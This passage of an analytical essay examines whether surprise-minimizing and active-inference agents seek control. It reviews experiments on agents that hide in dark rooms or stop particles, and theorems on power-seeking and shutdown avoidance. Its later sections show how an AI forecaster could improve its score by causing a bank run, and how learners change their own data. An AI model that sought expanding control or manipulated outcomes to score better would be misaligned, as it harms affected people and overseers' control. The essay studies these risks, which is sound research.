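
An agent that presses buttons at random will stop some particles by accident, so the random agent is the important comparison. SMiRL did worse than random on every measure of control in the table. It often went to the dark room and left the particles moving. The same kind of agent had learned to play Tetris, where the whole board is always in view.

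The information-gain agent usually watched things without trying to control them. On the small grid it kept the particles in view 55% of the time, about twice as often as the random agent, and stopped none of them. In Doom it turned until it found a monster nearby and then kept the monster in the center of its view. The monster's movements were hard to predict, so the agent could always learn more by watching, and it killed almost nothing. The pattern was weaker on the large grid, where the agent looked at the particles more than the random agent did but stopped about as many.

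IC2 took control in all three kinds of task, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. On the small grid it stopped nearly every particle, and on the large one it stopped more than twice as many as an agent acting at random. It also froze the box. In Doom, it rotated steadily and killed as many monsters as the expert.

The agent rewarded with the sum of niche creation and information gain did even better at stopping particles on the large grid and capturing the box. Rhinehart and colleagues describe it, along with the IC2 agent, as achieving a high degree of control in every environment, but in Doom it killed no monsters. They acknowledge that it behaved much like the spectator there, and suspect that the information term outweighed the niche-creation term. It captured the box by trapping it against a wall, where the box kept bouncing back and forth in the gap. The agent may have left the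 box moving because slight movement provides some information.

The results for niche creation by itself fit the argument less well. In the toy example, it was the only reward that clearly favored stopping the particle. But on the large grid, the niche-creation agent stopped no particles and never had one in view. In the box task, it saw the box 1% of the time. In Doom, it came about as close to sitting in a dark room as the game allows. It shot the monsters in front of it at the start, then turned back and forth over the part of the arena it had just cleared.

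Rhinehart and colleagues attribute IC2's better performance in Doom to the credit it gives for uncertainty, which encourages exploration. That may well be right about the training, since an agent that hides early on never finds out how much certainty it would gain by stopping the particles, and a little extra exploration could help it find out. But it means that the preference for stable beliefs wasn't enough by itself. Averaged over an episode, niche creation is the reward closest to their stated aim of minimizing the entropy of the agent's beliefs over time, and the two rewards that worked better both add something to it.

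A flaw in the learned model could also explain the hiding. The agent has an incentive to find a particle only if its model represents the particle while it is out of sight. If the model loses track of the particle, an agent in the dark room may be confident but wrong. The exploration policy was supposed to prevent this, but the published results don't show how well it succeeded for each reward.

The successes also call for caution because the experiments used only three seeds and tiny worlds. The agents had actions well suited to the task. In the rooms, they had an action that permanently stopped a moving object, and in Doom they could only turn or shoot. An agent that had to invent a way to make its surroundings predictable would face a much harder problem. Once everything has stopped, these tasks leave nothing left to control, so they can't show whether an agent would keep seeking more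 control.

### Predictable senses and a predictable world

Rhinehart and colleagues use their results to criticize a claim in the free-energy literature. In a 2010 paper on action, Friston and others argued that the entropy of an agent's sensory observations sets an upper limit on the entropy of the hidden states around it. If that were so, an agent that made its observations predictable would also make its world predictable, and the hiding strategy would fail.

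The proof assumes a diffeomorphism between states and observations, which is a smooth mapping with a smooth inverse, so one could work out the state from the observation. Rhinehart and colleagues reply that no real agent is in this position, because it can't perceive things outside its view. In the toy example, an agent in the dark room sees the same blank picture whichever of the four positions the particle is in. Its observations therefore have an entropy of 0 bits, while the particle's position has an entropy of 2 bits.

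This seems correct. A defender of the free-energy principle can still say that an agent keeps its own observations within bounds, since the hiding agent does that. But it no longer follows that the agent will bring order to anything beyond its senses. To get that result, a designer has to choose to give the agent a model of unseen things and an objective that takes its uncertainty into account.

### Agents that keep their options open

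Empowerment is a different measure of control, and it did badly in these tasks. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, define the empowerment of a state as the greatest possible mutual information between a sequence of the agent's actions and the state that results:

empowerment = max I(future state; actions)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent can choose its actions. The mutual information is the entropy of the future state minus the entropy that remains when one knows the actions. For example, an agent with four moves that reliably take it to four different squares has 2 bits of empowerment. If the floor is so slippery that the agent slides to one of those squares at random whatever it does, its future varies just as much but its empowerment is 0.

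An empowerment maximizer looks for situations where its choices would make a large difference. Tiomkin and colleagues built a controller that works this way. It balances an inverted pendulum, a rod that pivots at its base and falls over if left alone, without any reward for keeping it upright.

Rhinehart and colleagues tested a version that estimates empowerment from an image. It stopped no particles on either grid. Compared with the random agent, it captured the box slightly less often and killed only a couple more monsters. On the small grid, however, it kept the particles in view 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the random agent.

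The definition of empowerment suggests a reason. An agent next to a moving particle can stop it or leave it alone, and the two choices lead to different futures. Stopping the particle is permanent, so the agent then loses that choice. An agent that values empowerment therefore has some reason to stay near the particles and some reason not to stop them. This fits the agent's behavior in the small grid but not in the large one, where it never saw a particle. Its estimate of empowerment may have been poor there because it could see so little of the grid.

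The comparison shows that "control" can mean either stabilizing the world, which IC2 does by using up options, or having options, which is empowerment. The two don't always occur together, since an agent can have plenty of empowerment in a world that stays unpredictable until it acts.

### Other robots and living things

*Information is Power* introduces its method with an imaginary agent in a field with a wandering goat. While the goat is out of sight, the agent is uncertain where it is. To make its beliefs stable, the agent finds the goat and then builds a fence around it.

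Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if several robots with such rewards shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because that would remove its uncertainty about them. They add that an agent deployed without safeguards among living things might likewise learn to trap or destroy them. They allow one exception, for an agent that estimates it could avoid more future uncertainty by cooperating.

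They didn't test either scenario, so this is a prediction about what the reward would favor. It is reasonable because other agents and animals are among the least predictable things in most surroundings, and the reward doesn't distinguish a goat from a bouncing box. The exception for cooperation has the same basis, since the agent would cooperate with its neighbors only as long as that kept them predictable.

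A later experiment is a small-scale version of the scenario. Hugessen and colleagues designed a game in which butterflies fly at random around a map and the agent can catch them. A surprise-minimizing agent got no points for catching butterflies but learned to hunt them down, even on a 32-by-32 map where a random agent caught few. Catching them reduces surprise because flying butterflies keep forming new arrangements on the map.

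Another follow-up, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021), gave a SMiRL reward to a program that sets hourly electricity prices in a simulated office building. The simulated workers respond by moving some of their consumption to cheaper hours. The program's main reward was for reducing the building's energy costs, and the SMiRL term added a reward for observing familiar patterns of consumption. The program could increase this added reward by making the workers' consumption more regular.

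Consumption varied less from day to day with the surprise-minimizing program than with a program that had only the cost reward. The surprise-minimizing program also settled on its final strategy sooner, after around 50,000 steps instead of 110,000. Both programs ended up with the same cost reward.

Arnold and colleagues got the best results with a weight of 0.12 on the SMiRL term. At 0.01 the term made no noticeable difference, and at 0.25 or more the program did worse than it would have without the term, possibly because it explored too little. The program also moved so much consumption to the time just before the expensive hours that it created a large new peak there, which would be bad for the electricity grid if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues say that the rewards didn't account for this problem, and propose to change them.

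### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

When Hugessen and colleagues put a surprise-minimizing agent like the butterfly hunter in a static maze with a goal to find, it learned to stand in place. An agent rewarded for maximizing surprise explored the maze and reached the goal, but on the butterfly map it avoided the butterflies, because their movement was a good source of surprise. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player has to cross a road through traffic, the surprise minimizer scored zero.

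Hugessen and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to combine surprise minimization with surprise maximization. In 2021, Fickinger and others set a surprise-minimizing player against a surprise-maximizing one. In 2022, Zhao and others gave one agent both kinds of skill. Both systems alternated between the two drives on a fixed schedule.

Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose. At the start of each episode, a simple learning algorithm called a multi-armed bandit, which tries several options and increasingly picks the one that has paid best, decides whether the agent will seek surprise or avoid it. To judge how well the choice worked, the algorithm compares the entropy H of the states the agent visited with the entropy for an agent that moves at random:

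feedback = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

For example, if the random agent's entropy is 10 bits, an agent with an entropy of 4 bits gets feedback of 0.6, and so does one with 16 bits, because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference. Hugessen and colleagues reason that a random agent can't respond to what it sees, so an agent whose entropy is very different must be exerting some control.

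The switching agent did well in both the maze, where it chose to seek surprise, and Tetris, where it chose to avoid it. On the large butterfly map, it chose to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On the small map, it learned to seek surprise and left the butterflies alone. Catching and avoiding them changed the entropy by about the same amount on that map, so the feedback for catching them was not much higher, even though catching them scored points.

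The number of butterflies also affected the switching agent's choice. When the large map was crowded, even a random agent caught many butterflies by bumping into them, whereas the switching agent avoided them. When there were very few, the switching agent caught nearly all of them. At densities in between, it alternated between avoiding and catching them.

Hugessen and colleagues also tried five simplified Atari games that they hadn't designed for the purpose. The switching agent did about as well on Freeway as an agent trained on the score, and reasonably well on Breakout. But in Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, a skilled agent had roughly the same entropy as one that moved at random, so an agent could learn little about how to play by seeking or avoiding surprise.

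## Does active inference predict that control keeps growing?

The particle experiments left open how far a surprise-minimizing agent would extend its control in a larger world. Three claims about such agents are easy to confuse:

1. Some control: the agent will control part of its surroundings.
2. Cheap control: it will extend its control whenever this costs less than the surprise it saves.
3. Unlimited control: it will go on extending its control without end.

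The claim that a surprise-minimizing agent will seek some control needs the least demanding assumptions. Something in the agent's environment must keep surprising it, the agent must be able to stop the surprises, and hiding from them must not be easier. The IC2 agents, which had an incentive to reduce their uncertainty about things out of view, met these conditions in very small environments.

An agent can take all the easy opportunities for control only if it can foresee them. Its model has to represent sources of surprise that the agent hasn't dealt with yet, and the agent has to plan far enough ahead for the reduction in surprise to outweigh the effort of gaining control.

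Unlimited control also requires that there always be another source of surprise worth controlling. Whether there is depends on the agent's preferences and its world, and the instruction to minimize expected free energy doesn't specify either.

### Useful for almost any goal

The usual argument that AI systems would seek control relies on instrumental convergence, not surprise. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a convergent instrumental goal as something that would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates, including staying alive, protecting one's final goals from being changed, and acquiring resources and information. He treats many of them as forms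 of power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's definition contains an inference from something being useful for an agent's goals to the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even an agent that does pursue power may not pursue much of it. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad argues that predictions of catastrophe depend on agents pursuing power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

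In active inference, an agent has a reason to seek control if control lowers its expected free energy. But expected free energy also depends on what else the agent would observe along the way. If its preferences assign extremely low probability to seeing an injured person, a plan that injures people will have high expected free energy even if it would bring the agent a lot of control.

### An endless future

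One can argue that minimizing expected free energy amounts to instrumental convergence. Active inference doesn't specify how far ahead an agent should add up its expected free energy. For an animal the natural period is a lifetime, but an AI system might last indefinitely. Over such a long future, almost any agent could lower its total expected free energy by learning to predict further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. Agents with very different preferences would therefore all try to improve the same abilities.

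Over an endless future, however, total expected free energy is usually infinite. It is the sum of risk and ambiguity, and neither can be negative if the agent has a finite set of possible observations. A plan that adds 0.1 bits per step and a plan that adds 0.2 bits per step both have infinite totals, so we can't use the totals to tell which is better. It may be sensible to say that the agent could still improve gradually, by planning further ahead and acting more effectively, but this requires some other standard for what counts as an improvement. A designer could limit the horizon, discount later steps, or compare the average score per step. These choices can lead to very different amounts of control.

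The total can also be finite because the agent already has what it prefers. Suppose an agent's preferences assign all their probability to darkness, and it lives in a room that is certain to stay dark. Its risk and ambiguity are zero at every step, so better planning or more resources couldn't lower its score. It would have a reason to act only if it thought someone might open the door.

The argument also doesn't establish self-preservation, the most familiar convergent goal. An agent that stops existing stops adding to its total surprise, like the SMiRL agents that ended their episodes early. A designer can prevent this by treating death as a very improbable observation that lasts for the rest of the horizon. But then the agent protects itself because of the preferences the designer gave it, and another designer could have chosen different ones.

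### A row of noisy regions

An invented example shows how the horizon affects the amount of control an agent takes. The agent lives at one end of a long row of regions, numbered outward from 1. Region k adds 1/2^k bits to the agent's surprise at every step, so region 1 adds half a bit, region 2 a quarter, and all of them together about 1 bit. The agent can stop a region's disturbances by taking control of it, which adds 10 bits of surprise once.

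Over T steps, controlling region k saves T/2^k bits, so it is worthwhile if

T/2^k > 10

With a horizon of 100 steps, controlling region 3 would save 12.5 bits and controlling region 4 only 6.25, so the agent controls three regions. With 10,000 steps, controlling region 9 would save 19.5 bits and controlling region 10 only 9.8, so it controls nine. The agent controls only three times as many regions when the horizon is a hundred times as long, because the horizon has to double for each additional region.

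Different ways of avoiding an infinite total give different answers. If the agent discounts each step by 1% relative to the one before, an endless future counts as much as 100 undiscounted steps, and the agent stops at three regions. If it compares long-run averages, a one-time loss doesn't change the average, so every region is worth controlling, however distant and quiet. The unlimited claim is then true of this agent, but only because its designer chose averages.

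Distance may also fail to weaken the disturbances, since another agent can sometimes cause as much trouble from far away as from nearby. Suppose every region adds half a bit per step, and an agent always looks 100 steps ahead. Controlling any region would then save 50 bits, while taking control of it would add 10. If the agent can take one region per step, it will do so until none are left, because its objective doesn't limit how many it controls. Its expansion could still stop if each new region were harder to control than the last. If taking region k added 10k bits, the agent would take the first four but gain nothing from the fifth, which would add as many bits as it saved.

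Falling costs have the opposite effect. In the original row, where distant regions are quieter, suppose that each region the agent takes supplies resources that halve the cost of the next. Region k then costs 20/2^k bits and saves 100/2^k, so it always saves five times what it costs. This agent never has a reason to stop either, even though it looks only 100 steps ahead. This case is the closest the example comes to ordinary instrumental convergence, in which an agent wants resources because they make its other goals easier to achieve.

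### When a wall is better

Suppose the agent in the original row can instead build a wall for 15 bits. A perfect wall keeps out every disturbance, while a leaky one lets 5% through. These are the agent's total costs, including any surprise that remains:

| Strategy | 100 steps (bits) | 10,000 steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 10,000 |
| Control the worthwhile regions | 42.5 | 109.5 |
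| Build a perfect wall | 15 | 15 |
| Build a leaky wall | 20 | 515 |
| Build a leaky wall and control the worthwhile regions | 20 | 80.6 |

If a perfect wall is available, the agent hides behind it whether the horizon is 100 steps or 10,000. Behind a leaky wall, no region is worth controlling over 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps the leaks add up, and the best strategy is to build the wall and also control five regions. So an imperfect wall can reduce control without eliminating it.

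A perfect wall is even more attractive when distant regions cause as much disturbance as near ones, because it takes the same effort however many regions lie beyond it. But it helps only if the agent cares solely about disturbances that reach it. An agent with IC2's kind of objective, which depends on its beliefs about hidden states, could remain uncertain about what was happening outside. A wall is also a poor choice for an agent that prefers things found only outside, such as food, or that expects somebody to knock the wall down.

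### Which agents want more power?

Tarsney asks what one can predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. He represents its choices as a decision tree. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of "lotteries", meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, and a random process sets its utilities. This process favors no outcome in advance, can produce utilities in any range, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

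On the simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, though it may not care about the extra lotteries. A stricter definition requires the more powerful position to extend the available lotteries in every direction. The agent is then almost certain to choose it, and would accept some small risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might sometimes increase an agent's power in this way.

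Most choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so Tarsney tries two looser definitions that allow the outcomes to be relabeled before comparing the lotteries. Under one of them, a random agent is still more likely to choose the position with more power, while the other guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose that position as the one with less. All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked.

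He then proves that no complete ranking could reliably predict what random agents would choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 in A and 5/6 in B. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes gets 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B. The two agents want different kinds of power, so we can't predict which position each will choose without knowing something about its goals.

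Active-inference agents can differ in the same way. An agent with broad preferences may only need to prevent a few bad outcomes, and a wall might be enough. An agent that strongly prefers one unusual outcome probably has to affect much more of what happens. Narrow preferences don't always require more control, though, since an agent that prefers only darkness needs no more control once its room is secure.

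Tarsney's theorems don't apply directly to expected free energy, because the information term in expected free energy depends on the agent's beliefs and isn't simply an average of utilities over outcomes. The theorems do support the idea that information is useful. If gathering information takes no time or other resources, it never removes an option, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

He thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want this power unless their prospects were already very good or pursuing it required giving up a great deal. In a world with many powerful agents, where none can expect to gain that much power, he thinks the thesis may predict relatively little about what they will do.

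### Counting goals

Other theorems are meant to show that most goals favor keeping one's options open. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It concerns the different ways of rearranging any given assignment of rewards to states. If one move leads to a larger set of options than another, at least as many rearrangements favor that move as favor the other. In these models, shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so most rearrangements favor avoiding it.

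Thorstad replies with an example called Dreamland. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can move around but do nothing except count sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that rearrangements of the rewards tend to favor going in. So either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or sensible agents would treat Dreamland much like being shut down. In the second case, the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to how attractive it is. The problem is easy to see with a surprise-minimizing agent, because a dark room with a thousand shades of darkness would count as a place with many options.

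He also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by rearranging its rewards. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will want to shut down. Swapping its values would often produce an agent that avoids shutdown, but this matters only if the designers could easily have produced that agent by mistake. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, complains that many theorems assume almost nothing about what designers will do. This is a large omission in active inference, where the designer often writes the preferences directly.

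The same paper reports results by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that only a few goals are convergent if one assumes little about designers. Agents tend to keep their options open, preserve their current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Leaving less to chance is close to what a surprise minimizer already does. But we can't infer from this tendency how much an agent would give up to follow it, and in the row of regions, the amount the agent had to give up determined whether it stopped at three.

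As Tarsney says, Gallow and Thorstad mostly argue that nobody has adequately supported the claim that agents will seek power, rather than trying to prove that agents won't. Their criticism is strong against the claim that agents will seek unlimited control, but weaker against the claim that they will seek control that takes little effort to get. The preferences and horizon of the agent in the row are specified, so we can calculate that it will take three regions without considering what other goals it might have had.

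### Paths that nobody planned

Animals change their surroundings in ways that suit them, which biologists call niche construction. Earthworms, for example, alter the structure and chemistry of their soil. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) simulated a version of this with an active-inference agent. The simulation was based on the "desire path" that appears in a park when people keep taking the same shortcut across the grass.

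The simulated agent had 16 moves to get from the bottom left corner of an 8×8 grid to the top left. Some squares were open and others closed, and the agent preferred to reach the target without stepping on closed ones. But it could see only the square it was on and plan only one move ahead. It kept a tally for each square of how often it had found it open or closed. The smaller the starting tally, the faster new observations changed the agent's beliefs.

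The maze also had a tally for each square. Every visit added 1 to the square's count for "open", so a path became easier to use the more the agent walked on it. Bruineberg and colleagues made some mazes malleable and others rigid by changing the maze's starting counts. If a closed square starts with a count of 1 for "closed" and almost nothing for "open", one visit gives it about a 50% chance of being open. If the count for "closed" starts at 16, one visit gives it only about a 6% chance.

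After four trials, the fast learner in a rigid maze had found the shortest open route. In a malleable maze it took the same route, although its earlier attempts had begun to open a shorter one. It had learned at once that the squares on the shorter route were closed and never tried them again. The slow learner in a malleable maze kept heading straight for the target over closed squares until it had worn a path through them, without learning that it had done so.

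Bruineberg and colleagues then compared the agents' free energy over 32 trials. The fast learner in the rigid maze did best, even though it had changed its surroundings very little. The fast learner in the malleable maze did worse for a while because it kept altering the maze it was trying to predict. The slow learner in the malleable maze improved gradually as its path opened up, while the slow learner in the rigid maze remained mildly surprised.

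These results support a modest version of the claim about easy control. Minimizing free energy can lead an agent to reshape its surroundings when they change more easily than its beliefs. But learning to live with a predictable maze worked better than changing a malleable one. The agents also didn't choose to build paths. Bruineberg and colleagues say they could have given the agent knowledge of its effect on the maze, so that it planned a route and then carved it, but they left this out to see what would emerge without planning. The experiment therefore can't show whether a better-informed agent would make more paths than it needed. It is also a simulation, and although the earthworm example shows that animals alter their surroundings, it doesn't show that they do so to reduce surprise.

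### Tools, partners and rivals

People seem to want more control as they acquire better tools. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to predictive organisms being attracted to opportunities to increase their empowerment. On this account, people feel good when their prediction error falls faster than expected. Once they get used to the faster rate that a new technology allows, older methods no longer satisfy them, as when cars replaced horses. If this is right, no fixed level of control would satisfy people for long, and control would tend to keep growing.

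However, this is a hypothesis about human feelings, and expected free energy doesn't reward improvement in this way. An agent whose score is already zero in a dark room wouldn't become bored there. Schoeller and colleagues also treat better prediction and greater empowerment as going together, but the particle experiments suggest that the two can conflict.

Control also takes energy. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring an agent's capacity for control per joule over a fixed horizon. Expected free energy has no separate term for energy, so using energy deters an active-inference agent only through the observations it leads to. A robot that strongly prefers a full battery has a reason not to take control of distant regions, but a robot with no preference about its battery may have no such reason.

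Interventions can be risky, and *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) presents the cautious behavior prescribed by expected free energy as an advantage for safety. But caution can also lead an agent to seek control. Suppose an agent's preferences give a break-in a probability of one in a million, which makes its surprisal 19.9 bits. If a neighbor has a 1% chance of breaking in at each step, the threat adds about 20 bits of expected surprisal over 100 steps. If removing the threat added only 10 bits, the agent would do so, unless the attempt were more than 50% likely to provoke a break-in.

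Cooperation might make the neighbor predictable with fewer bits than control would take. Schoeller and colleagues describe trust as having precise beliefs about how a partner will respond to one's actions, and say that two agents that share a model can predict each other and reduce their errors together. If the agent in the row could reach a reliable agreement with region 1 using 2 bits, it would have no reason to use 10 bits to control it.

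Agents can be predictable to each other even when the arrangement is unfair. Bruineberg and colleagues suggest that when several agents interact, one that is slow to revise its beliefs may force more flexible agents to adapt to it. This could look like cooperation even though one agent largely determines what the others do.

Agreement is harder when agents prefer incompatible things. Tarsney notes that power isn't always competitive. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each has the power to choose the toppings. But if they want different toppings and none will defer, one person's power to get a particular pizza limits everyone else's. Two surprise minimizers that both prefer a quiet room could share one, but two that prefer different temperatures would keep surprising each other as long as both could adjust the thermostat.

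A long horizon makes control more valuable, but it does the same for a durable wall or a lasting agreement. It favors control over these alternatives when an agent can neither shut its rivals out nor rely on their promises. If the agent also models what rivals might do out of sight, and each success makes the next one easier, then under active inference it has a reason to keep expanding its control. An agent with modest preferences and a secure room has no such reason, even if it expects to live forever.

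## Would an AI trained only to predict try to make the world predictable?

The agent in the row of regions could act, and its score depended on everything it later observed. By contrast, developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of existing text, adjusting it to lower the surprisal of each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. This training minimizes surprise in the strict sense, but it gives the model no reason to control anything.

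### Predicting text that already exists

Suppose the words "the cat sat on the" continue with "mat" in 60% of the training texts and with "sofa" in the other 40%. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average surprisal of 1 bit. Predicting 60% and 40% lowers the average to 0.97 bits, the minimum possible. A model that gave "mat" 98% and "sofa" 2% would average 2.28 bits, because its surprisal would be high whenever "sofa" appeared.

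As before, this average is an entropy plus a divergence. The entropy of the text is 0.97 bits in this example, and training can't change it, because the training program shows the model the real next word whatever the model predicted. Training can only reduce the divergence, by making the model more accurate. SMiRL's Tetris player could also reduce the entropy by keeping the board tidy, because its moves affected what it saw next.

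No matter how capable the model is or how well it understands its training, it can't improve its score by influencing the text, because people finished writing the text before training began.

### A forecast that helps make itself true

Predictions can affect outcomes once people read them and act on them. For example, a widely read forecaster might publish the probability that e-book format A will beat its rival, B, and become the standard. Buyers want whichever format will win. If the forecast is 50%, they split, and A wins half the time. If it is 98%, nearly everyone buys A, and A wins 98% of the time.

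Both forecasts are accurate, since each one states the probability that results from publishing it. But they don't score equally well. The expected logarithmic loss, which is the average surprisal of the outcome under the forecast, is 1 bit for the forecast of 50%. For the forecast of 98% it is

−0.98 log₂(0.98) − 0.02 log₂(0.02) = 0.14 bits

The divergence is zero in both cases, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the entropy of the outcome. Suppose a company tests many forecasters, each in its own market, and keeps the ones with the lowest loss. It will tend to keep those that predicted 98% and end up with more predictable markets, even if no forecaster intended this.

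The usual theory of scoring leaves out cases where the forecaster can influence the event. It studies "proper" scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper that explicitly assumes the forecaster has no such influence. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed for yes-or-no forecasts that a proper rule can reward manipulation without that assumption.

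Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out the more general theory. They point out that the logarithmic score is the usual training loss of language models with its sign reversed. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

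f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. These are the only honest forecasts, in the sense that the AI would still believe them after publishing them. Their expected losses follow from the formula, as does that of one dishonest forecast:

| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability | Entropy of the outcome (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Expected loss (bits) |
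|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

Among the honest forecasts, 10% and 90% score equally well and both beat 60%, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it. But the forecast with the best score is about 97%. Slightly overstating the danger worsens the score by 0.02 bits, but it also frightens enough readers to make the outcome easier to predict. Even the best reassuring forecast scores worse, at 0.43 bits. An AI that knew the formula and cared only about its score would therefore forecast a run and bring one about.

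Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this applies beyond banks. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score almost never exactly matches the probabilities that result from it, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In simulations with five possible outcomes, randomly chosen effects and a quadratic score instead of the logarithmic one, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

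Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. With two outcomes, a rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability being forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily good accuracy. Even if a rule made the AI honest, the AI would still prefer some honest forecasts to others, and its top choice would always be an extreme one rather than a mixture of the others.

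### Training that ignores the influence

All of this assumes that the AI considers its forecast's effects when choosing it. Developers could instead collect the outcomes that follow a forecast, adjust the forecast to match them as though the forecast had not affected them, and repeat. In the bank example, an AI that starts by publishing 50% finds that runs happen 47.6% of the time, moves to 47.6%, and drifts down over many rounds to 10%. One that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Neither moves to 97%, because at 10% and 90% the forecast already matches how often runs happen.

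Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, and they think such an AI could be safer. It still influences outcomes, since the AI that started at 70% ends up causing runs. But it causes them because of where it started, and its training never favored the run for being more predictable.

Training a language model on recorded text works like a single round of this procedure, because the outcomes are fixed while the model changes. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained purely on historical data may not learn to take account of its own influence. Their caution seems right, because a capable model could learn from its training text that forecasts affect markets. It would then know how to exploit the effect, but training would not have rewarded it for doing so.

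### Learners that changed what they had to predict

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether simple learners would exploit changes that they cause in their own data. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by modeling its readers better, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

In one test, a learner repeatedly guessed two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Guessing zero for both was best for the current round, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them stopped the other from varying on the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Always guessing just over 0.5 for that one number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes all the error on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25.

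Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each guess to reduce the error on the current round, almost never made the bad guess that improved later results. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often made the bad guess. The measure of performance was the same as before, and only the training method had changed.

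Krueger and colleagues' other test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the agent's score by half a point on the current round but lowers it by a full point on the next, so an agent that always defects scores −0.5 a round and one that always cooperates scores 0. They set the agent to maximize only its score on the current round, so it should have defected. It usually did, but population-based training with large populations and short intervals often produced agents that cooperated.

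This happened even when the replacement step followed every round, which seems to leave no time for a long-term benefit to count. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five agents that all cooperate until one starts defecting. The defector earns half a point while the rest earn nothing, so the method copies it over one of the others. On the next round, the copy earns half a point because it benefits from its predecessor's cooperation, but the original defector loses half a point, so the method replaces it with another copy. The defectors keep replacing one another, so they never take over.

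Cooperation also emerged without population-based training. Q-learning, a common algorithm, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even though it too was set to consider only the current reward. This happened only after Krueger and colleagues had set up its starting conditions to make it possible. The algorithm tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated the round before.

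They then built a toy news service with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, and became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. They ran 20 recommenders at a time and repeated the experiment 20 times. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the mix of readers changed faster, and the readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

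Some of that narrowing would have happened anyway, because Krueger and colleagues built it into the simulation. They compared recommenders at the same accuracy and found that population-based training caused extra change only above 60% accuracy. Below that, it caused less change than ordinary training. They suggest that only fairly good recommenders can take advantage of the effect.

They also tried to fix this by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's efforts benefited the next one. This brought results on the two simple tests almost back to normal, though with 10 learners and replacement after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. The fix didn't work in the news simulation, perhaps because the copies had become different enough to need different recommendations.

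### An incentive without a plan

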